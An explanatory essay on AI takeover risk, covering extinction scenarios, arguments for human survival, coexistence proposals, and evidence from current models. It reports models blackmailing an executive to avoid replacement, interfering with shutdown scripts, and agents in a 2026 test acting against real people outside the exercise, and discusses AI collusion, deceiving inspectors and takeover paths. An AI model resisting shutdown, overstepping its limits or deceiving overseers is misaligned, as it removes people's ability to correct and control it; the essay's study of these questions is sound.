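Rival AI systems would help only if some of them were on people's side. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system realizes what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it against the humans. Lifland thinks misaligned systems could probably cooperate, but is unsure because it would depend on how similar their goals were. If one system were aligned and another were not, people would have to work out which to believe, and each might be accusing the other. This is a good reason to develop reliable tests of a system's goals in advance.

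### Would institutions adapt?

Governments have learned to regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, usually after accidents. A series of small AI failures could teach them to regulate AI too. The government in *AI 2027* adapts by demanding security clearances, tightening export controls and putting its own people on the committee that oversees OpenBrain. But it devotes much of its effort to beating China, and the committee makes the wrong decision.

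Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences, and C_control for society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens even while institutions improve. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula cannot give a date or a danger level. The gap might leave an adequate margin of safety even as it widens, or already be too large even if it stays constant.

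A takeover as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would give institutions only months to learn from accidents. A gradual takeover would give them decades, but by then officials might be relying on AI systems to detect problems.

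## Would a takeover kill everyone?

AI systems that took control of the world would not necessarily kill everyone. They might leave a few survivors, or let billions of people live on without political power.

Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to bring about, so the claim that it will happen needs the most support. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the academic literature, points out that killing everyone would take events that are historically very improbable or unprecedented. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that asteroids and natural plagues are unlikely to cause extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about an opponent that plans, because people have never faced one more capable than themselves.

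### What an argument for extinction has to show

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a "pathway-and-barrier" approach, which involves tracing a disaster from its beginning and identifying what might stop it at each step. In their main example, an AI-related hazard has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, and attempts to intervene fail. A civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and people then fail to survive or recover. Showing that AI can shut down a power grid, for example, would be evidence for only an early step in this sequence.

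They also describe six barriers that might fail in turn: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally survival or recovery. They give no probabilities, but some made-up ones show why it matters whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose each has an even chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

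If a takeover would disable the last three barriers together, there are only four independent chances to stop the disaster, and the probability that all four fail is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent. A long list of barriers is less reassuring if one event can remove several of them.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try to.

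The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but the team concluded that even if an AI system launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer still calls the result of such a war "cataclysmic".

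Disease was harder to dismiss. If a disease killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people, the number left alive would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. A disease that spared one person in ten thousand would leave about 800,000 survivors. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995 percent of people, sparing one in two million.

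The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, however. A city of a million would have about a hundred, probably without running water or medical care, and they would have to find each other before they could rebuild anything. But the calculation assumes that the disease reaches everyone, and some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard the news. The team thought that a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill almost everyone it reached, but an AI system would still have to kill the people in isolation. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that it could not determine whether extinction was likely in this case, but could not rule it out.

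The third case was deliberate warming of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of these gases would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it says AI's role is unclear. Vermeer's summary, that extinction would be "very hard", may therefore understate how close the study came to refuting its hypothesis.

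In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI system would need four things:

1. the goal of causing extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without human maintenance

The last is easy to overlook. If a plague killed the staff of power stations and data centers, the AI system that had released it would soon shut down, before it could hunt for survivors. Vermeer does not think any of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

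Survivors might still die out later. The RAND report warns that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. It also warns that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single one would have to reach everyone.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Someone could accept all of RAND's calculations and still reject this judgment about what the benefits are worth. Vermeer would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic monitoring, which would help whether the danger came from AI or from people.

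### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply a month after the study. It objected that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom win by killing all their opponents. They first show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and then they can do as they like.

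The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombs killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and the country surrendered. If an AI system could win control while killing as small a share of people, it could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

The reply is right that RAND studied the harder problem. Most of the obstacles RAND found come from free people, who isolate themselves, monitor the atmosphere, refuse to help and investigate suspicious factories. People ruled by an AI system might be unable to do any of this. Even the need for human maintenance would only delay the system, because it could have people build robots before harming them, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

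The Dutch example makes conquest look a little too easy. Germany had already invaded with a powerful army and threatened to bomb other cities, so the Dutch surrendered because of much more than one air raid. An AI system would need an equally convincing threat. But the Netherlands regained its freedom in 1945 because foreign armies defeated Germany, and a world under AI control would have no one outside it to help.

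The occupation shows the limit of the argument. The Germans had power over everyone, but whom they killed depended on what they wanted. Control allowed them to murder about three quarters of the country's Jews, while most other inhabitants survived. The Observatory shows that a ruling AI system could kill everyone if it chose to, but RAND deliberately left out the question of whether it would.

### Reasons to kill

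In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons an AI completely indifferent to people could kill them. The first, as in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, is that people and other living things contain resources it could use. The second is that its activities could kill people even if it had no use for their bodies. For example, Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

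His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might become a serious rival to the first. Soares expects killing people would be easier than watching them forever. He compares humanity to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses still exist mostly because some people like them, and he doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI system feel that way about people.

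Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that he finds it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate as a side effect than that collectors around the Sun would kill people. This also shows why the first item on RAND's list may not be necessary after a takeover. As long as people can object and intervene, something probably has to aim at extinction to cause it. A system in full control could cause it without aiming to, just as builders who drain a marsh can wipe out a frog species without knowing it exists.

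Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for extinction. A single AI system in control would lose almost nothing by slowing down for a few days to keep Earth habitable, but for a system at war with an equal, a few days might decide the outcome. He also expects weaker systems to have more reason to kill people, because they might have no other way to be safe, while a very powerful system could make sure people were harmless without killing them. Rivalry between AI systems could therefore make a takeover harder but also deadlier.

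### The price of leaving people alive

The best argument for survival is that keeping humans alive would take very little of the energy available to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the amount in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output of around 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing food takes much more energy than the body uses, but even all the sunlight that reaches Earth is only one part in 2.2 billion of that output.

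Keeping people alive would probably set a superintelligence back more through delay than through the energy required. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cheap things still don't happen without a reason. Most people could easily afford to feed the nearest anthill and never do. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, applies Earth's share of the Sun's light to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault:

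$170 billion × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77.

Bernard Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it, and an AI system might likewise not leave Earth its sunlight just because it could do without it. The comparison is partly fair, but Earth already has its sunlight. Arnault also doesn't take $77 from strangers, and leaving people with what they have requires less generosity than giving them money. This distinction would protect humanity only if the AI system recognized it too.

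Christiano points out that people pay for many things they care about only slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI system's preferences to be similarly messy, so he would not be surprised if it cared slightly about the civilization that built it.

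A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputes that an AI that cared slightly about people would give up a little to keep them alive. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, a system that slightly preferred a living Earth might always prefer another galaxy. Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that people often behave this way. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. His answer is consistent, and this kind of concern would save people, but he does not show that training produces it.

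An AI's concern for people might also take a harmful form. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a system that wanted to preserve people might first edit them to suit its taste, much as conservationists might remove agonizing parasites from nature if they could. It might also keep people as digital minds, or freeze society's values as they stood in the 2020s. Some of these futures would be terrible, but not all of them are extinctions, so they support the claim that a takeover would be a disaster better than the claim that it would kill everyone. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI system rewires their mind into a very different one without consent, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival.

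### Could it fear being watched?

An AI system that had apparently seized power might suspect that someone had staged the situation to see what it would do. *Superintelligence* mentions a version of this idea, and David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it to a 2007 message board post. Christiano describes how people who had safely built powerful AI could run simulations in which other AI systems wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A system that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people.

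Because sparing people is so cheap, the suspicion could be very slight. Suppose it costs the system a billionth of its future resources, and the reward would be worth a thousandth of them. Kindness then pays if the chance of being in such a simulation is above

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI would spare humans in case it was being simulated. A system that took such remote possibilities seriously would also have to consider others, such as an alien that gets upset if the system doesn't kill the humans. They see no particular reason why the simulators would favor kindness. In Christiano's version, the simulators are human and so would want people to survive. But this works only if humanity succeeds somewhere and the system acts on tiny probabilities, so it would be unreliable as a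 safeguard. People might also offer a system real trade or legal rights, but those would have to be in place before it had taken everything.

### How likely is survival?

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone." They compare the danger to drinking poison, and survival to a miracle cure that leaves you paralyzed from the neck down. Soares was more cautious about the details in the discussion with Christiano, saying he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity, for example in a zoo that aliens had paid for.

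Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at about 25 percent. He attributes roughly 15 points of this to industrial growth, 5 to the takeover itself and 4 to an active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51, or about half.

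Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and they depend heavily on his guess that there is an 85 percent chance the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He thinks such a motive would be enough about 80 percent of the time, which gives a 68 percent chance that it protects people from the effects of industry. One reader put the chance of even such a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance of protection to 12 percent and removes most of the basis for Greenblatt's optimism.

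People would survive a hostile takeover only if the system cared too little about them to leave them in charge, but enough to give up a little for their sake. Soares thinks that making a system care even a tiny bit, and lastingly, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. Christiano thinks many kinds of mind would care that much. Humans often combine the two attitudes, as when a government takes land from its inhabitants and then sets some aside for them, so the combination is at least possible. That makes near-certainty of extinction hard to justify, but it offers no reliable way to choose between a 25 percent and an 80 percent probability of extinction.

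### Who would intend it?

AI could also contribute to mass killing even if no AI system intends it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider how all or almost all people could be killed. They distinguish five cases by who, if anyone, intends the killing, and illustrate each with a story, offered as a possibility to avoid rather than a prediction.

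| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, outnumber human voters and customers, and replace farmland with solar panels | Most remaining people, largely from hunger |
| States | Governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and each counterattack triggers another | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its own government releases a disease and keeps the vaccine to bargain with | Most people |
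| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity gone rehearses its attack in simulated worlds | Most people or everyone |
| AI systems | Two systems seize power, keep the survivors comfortable until robots can run the economy, then use them as raw material | Everyone |

"Intends to kill" is broad here. A government that means to destroy only an enemy's army still belongs in the second row if the war escalates and kills almost everyone.

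Most of the stories don't end in extinction in the strict sense. Only the last one clearly leaves nobody alive, and in it the takeover comes first and the killing much later, as the Observatory describes. These endings fit RAND's finding that the final survivors are the hardest to reach. States and companies usually want some people to live, starting with their own, and a small group of killers would have to keep killing after the society that supplied them had collapsed. An AI system with its own robots would not have that reason to spare people, and it would not need human society to supply it.

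The taxonomy also shows the limits of alignment. In the second row, the drones retaliate as their governments programmed them to, and in the fourth, the AI systems help the people using them. Making AI systems more obedient would not prevent either disaster. Governments would need other safeguards, such as requiring humans to decide whether to retaliate and stopping small groups from getting the means to kill on that scale.

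## How could people and superintelligent systems live together?

Advocates of coexistence think people can live well alongside superintelligent systems, or at least alongside AI far more capable than today's. They disagree on most other points, including whether the systems would need good goals and whether people would still be in charge. An objection that refutes one of their views may therefore not refute the others.

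### Tools under human control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of the tool view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades while people stayed in control. In their account, capable systems have to gain power before they can escape control. They would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power than try to make powerful systems behave well, as alignment researchers do.

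Engineers already know many ways to supervise AI systems. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, which security specialists call least privilege. It can also make the system's actions reversible, install circuit breakers that stop the system when a measurement passes a set limit, and have simpler, more reliable programs check the system's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time on this kind of supervision, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to minding machines.

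Narayanan and Kapoor also expect plenty of time to adapt. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. That figure is now old, but their argument does not depend on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say rapid gains in capability would not refute their view, because the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI systems. They add that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard.

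The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that last claim and five others. A circuit breaker works partly because electricity does not plan around it, but an AI system with its own goals might behave well during inspections or talk an employee into giving it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. But a system might not need to do that. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power by convincing leaders that trusting it is in their interests.

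Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on companies having good reasons to be careful. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. As with social media, the harm from a gradual takeover would be harder to trace to a cause than the harm from a car crash. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may be under the most pressure to hand decisions to fast machines.

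*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and do not claim to know what would follow the world they describe. Their advice is useful for any system that people can still restrict, but it doesn't explain how to live with one that people can't restrict.

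### Aligned AI and faster progress

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most detailed account of how AI could go well in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. People might then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps live twice as long. He does not expect a bigger speedup, because experiments and clinical trials take time.

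Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is similarly hopeful in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks the change will feel manageable because people will get used to each step before the next. He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

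Both essays are mainly about what could happen if alignment works, and they give little reason to think that it will. Amodei returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he warned about mass unemployment, AI-equipped dictatorships, terrorists with biological weapons and AI systems that turn against their makers. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, but takes the possibility seriously. This is consistent with his earlier essay, because the benefits it describes depend on avoiding these dangers.

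Alignment might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not a system goes rogue. This is partly because superintelligence would make dangerous technologies easier to create. A system that refused to help murderers would be safer than a perfectly obedient one, but someone would have to decide what else it should refuse.

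Amodei's answer in 2024 was partly geopolitical. He hoped that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). That would protect people's freedom only if those countries stayed democratic even after their governments needed far fewer human workers and soldiers.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how people could live with AI systems whose goals are somewhat wrong. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can switch it off or retrain it. A capable system with different goals would have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a prisoner's dilemma, with made-up payoffs:

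| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust a promise of peace, because the loser of a war could not take the winner to court. Salib and Goldstein think that a legal right not to be switched off would fail too, because people could not assure an AI system that they would still respect that right as AI became more capable.

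They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A system might then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing time. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides could keep making deals. If a round of trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 rounds are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

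This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but that is too optimistic. If each round is worth only a fraction *d* as much as the one before, trading forever is worth

3 ÷ (1 − *d*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, the total never passes 3,000, and a surprise attack pays better however long the trading could last. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the AI system would have to be patient and expect the arrangement to last. Fear could also ruin the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade pays best, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well.

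They cite evidence that trade can reduce conflict between groups of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a side that could do all the other's work better and faster.

### What people could sell

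A system that is better than people at everything could still gain from hiring them, because of comparative advantage. Each side does the jobs for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend a day designing medicines or repairing computers. If the person gives up less medicine design for each computer repaired, the system could gain by hiring the person to do repairs and spending its own time on medicines.

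| | Designs per day | Repairs per day | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| **One person** | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The system needs 20 repairs a day. If it does them itself, they take a fifth of its day and it produces only 800 designs. If it hires ten people and pays them 4 designs for each repair, it produces 1,000 designs, pays out 80 and keeps 920, which is 120 more than it would have made otherwise. Each person earns 8 designs a day instead of making 1.

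But this comparison assumes that the system has to leave people their land and energy. Suppose it could use the land and power that support those ten people to run more computers, which would produce another 500 designs a day. If it took them and did its own repairs, it would have 800 + 500 = 1,300 designs a day, which is 380 more than it gets by trading. In general, taking pays better than trading when

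*L* − *C* > *G*,

where *L* is what the land and energy would be worth to the system each day, *C* is the daily cost of seizing and holding them, and *G* is its daily gain from trade. Comparative advantage explains why *G* can be above zero. It does not make *G* larger than *L*.

A rough calculation suggests how large *L* could be. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person. Solar panels on that much land could supply about 60 kilowatts on average, enough to run dozens of today's best AI chips. For a system to leave the land to people, each person's labor would have to be worth more to it than those chips, unless taking the land was difficult or the system had some other reason not to.

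*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky, who notes that comparative advantage did not keep horses from being sent to glue factories once cars arrived. A horse may still have been the better choice for some jobs, but it also had to earn more than its keep. Human wages could likewise fall below the price of food if AI systems wanted the same land and energy. Yudkowsky adds that trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land was not necessarily the most profitable choice for Europeans, because the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labor.

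Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would fail to protect people in some circumstances. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it should hire people to look after its computers and pay them in things like vaccine formulas, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, which people also use, its best plan is to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." A very capable system might end that shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But there are infinitely many primes, so it could always use more resources, and it might run short of land next.

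In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, Stock (2026) doubts that AI would want the Earth. He thinks it would prefer the cold vacuum of space, and that people are cheap, eager servants who already build its power stations and chip factories. But computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, where heat can escape only as radiation, and all the factories are on Earth. People would also be safe only while AI needed them. Stock imagines an AI system that waits a century until people rely on it for everything and then switches itself off, after which 95 percent of them die within months. He does not expect this, but it illustrates well how people who are useful to AI can become dependent on it.

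### Law as protection

People would be safer if AI systems respected human property even when human labor was worth nothing. One reason for AI systems to do so is that war destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. By fighting, each side would get an average of 40 percent of the original resources, so both would gain from a deal that gives each of them more than that.

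A deal would still be possible if the sides were very unequal, but it could be a poor one for people. Suppose the AI side had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of all resources. It could expect to get about 94 percent of the resources by fighting, so people could not bargain for more than about 6 percent. In a much richer world, that might be plenty. But people's share would shrink toward nothing as the AI side's victory became more certain and less destructive. Salib and Goldstein agree that granting rights would make no difference to a system that could win with almost no losses.

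In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care more about sharing laws with robots than about sharing values. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to keep the peace with very different strangers. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks choosing which robots to live with will be like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to respect their property. If robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, Hanson expects people could live comfortably on their savings, though they would no longer be at the center of things.

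Retirees live safely among younger and stronger people, but those people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, unlike AI systems. Colonial governments often enforced contracts among settlers while breaking treaties with the people whose land they had taken. Hanson's hope therefore depends on AI systems being unwilling or unable to make an exception for human property.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that an AI system that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. That is true, but law is appealing because it might work even if nobody knows how to build a system that wants people to be happy.

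Legal rights could also make AI more dangerous, because a system with money could buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities private. They also point out that a system with property has something to lose, so a court could fine it. They admit that a system people might have defeated earlier could use the years of peace to become unbeatable. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful system without rights will almost certainly attack. If many such systems would never attack even without rights, people would gain less from granting rights and would still face the risks of doing so.

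### Systems that care about people

Geoffrey Hinton proposed a different solution at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He does not think people can keep more intelligent systems submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. He admitted that he does not know how to do this.

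If agents tend to preserve their goals, as Bostrom argues, a system that really cared about people would have a reason to keep caring. The hard part is making it care in the first place. Evolution produced maternal love because babies carry their mothers' genes, and AI training has no equivalent. A mother also cares most about her own child, and a system equally devoted to its owner could be terrible for everyone else.

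The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the same conference that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, but humanity might never become as capable as the AI looking after it. People could be safe, healthy and loved, yet permanently disempowered. Good parents try to make their children independent, so a system modeled on them would need to value people's freedom as well as their welfare.

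### Merger and succession

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by merging with it, which would leave no separate group of machines to take over from people. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny devices will connect human brains to computers in the 2030s, and that this will expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Merging with AI requires brain technology to keep up with AI, which is unlikely if medical devices need years of human trials and software does not. It is also unclear who would control a merged mind. If the machine part did all but a millionth of the thinking, the person might have little control, and the machine part would still need to be aligned with the person's goals.

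The roboticist Hans Moravec is content for machines to replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who will support their aging parents for a while and then go their own way as people fade out. He also suggests that individuals could join them by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer. The surgeon would work layer by layer, checking with the patient each time that nothing felt different, until the whole mind ran on the machine.

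Moravec accepts most of what the pessimists predict but does not think it would be a disaster. His disagreement with them is therefore mostly about values. It also depends on whether the machines would be conscious, because I. J. Good thought that a world of unconscious machines would be worth nothing. Even if they were conscious, people who wanted to live, or to have human grandchildren, could reasonably object to letting the machines decide when humans die.

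### Where the optimists and pessimists part

| View | Does alignment have to work? | How many systems can share power? | How fast can change be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | No, if people keep limiting what systems can do | Many, none with much power | Slow enough for institutions to adapt |
| **Aligned AI** | Yes | Even one could be enough, but whoever directs it matters greatly | Fast, if alignment comes first |
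| **Trade and law** | Only partly | Enough to make breaking the law costly | Slow enough that no system becomes unbeatable |
| **Care** | Yes, at least in how systems treat people | Even one could be enough | Fast, if the care lasts |
| **Merger** | Yes, inside the merged mind | Many, including enhanced people | No faster than people can upgrade |
| **Succession** | No, if the successors' lives are worthwhile | Any number | Any speed |

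The takeover argument assumes that developers will fail to give powerful systems the goals they intend. Amodei, Altman and Hinton hope to prevent that failure, while supporters of tools or trade hope to survive it. Their proposals depend less on alignment and more on limits and laws, which work only while somebody has the power to enforce them.

The number of powerful systems therefore matters. Yann LeCun expects many. Koçak and colleagues summarize his view that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, and that everyone's personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect one country or company to dominate think AI research done by AI would turn even a small lead into one rivals could never close. If they are right, the leader would have little need to trade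 with anyone or obey a common law.

The speed of change affects both questions. If AI takes decades to change the economy, people have time to correct alignment mistakes, and competitors have time to catch up. If the most important changes take months, the balance of power that makes court rulings enforceable might shift before a court can decide a case about an AI system's property.

Most of these optimists also support safety measures. Altman, Amodei and Hinton all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and Salib advises the Center for AI Safety, which published it. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) calls AI one of the best ways for humanity to advance, but says it would be "hubris or insanity" to think building it carries no risk. Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he feared losing benefits in fields such as medicine and preferred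 narrower measures. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions based on fear of superintelligence, but they support safety rules for particular industries and want society to become better at withstanding failures. In 2025 they were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what the two groups agreed on.

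## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Researchers can check whether today's AI agents already do some of what the takeover argument predicts, though they can't experiment on a superintelligence. Early examples came mostly from toy programs, like the agent that hoarded keys, but newer ones come from models as capable as those people use at work. Some of these models misbehaved in staged scenarios, and in July 2026 two groups of agents acted against real people and companies.

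### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic published the best-known staged test in June 2025. A model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair, but Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to reveal it in 96 percent of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the post in which Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested showed some willingness to do such things. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and said it knew of no such case in real use.

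The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced. An inbox containing both a deadline and a secret also looks like a test, so the models might have been playing along. Claude Opus 4's results count against that explanation. When the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

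Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested resistance to shutdown the same year, using a design described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it saw a notice that the next use of the command would start a script that deactivated the model. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models interfered with the script, up to 97 percent of the time in some versions of the test.

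*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more cautious. It points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also separates three claims: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations today, that some future systems will too unless developers do a lot to prevent it, and that some of those future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim, but a takeover requires something like the third.

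The models had questions left to answer, so they may have avoided shutdown to finish their work rather than to save themselves. That would still be a concern, because Bostrom's paperclip maximizer also avoids shutdown only so that it can keep making paperclips.

### A test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of their systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents were working on a hacking exercise that required them to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the developers' safety filters off, a common way to find out the most a model can do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's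 Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

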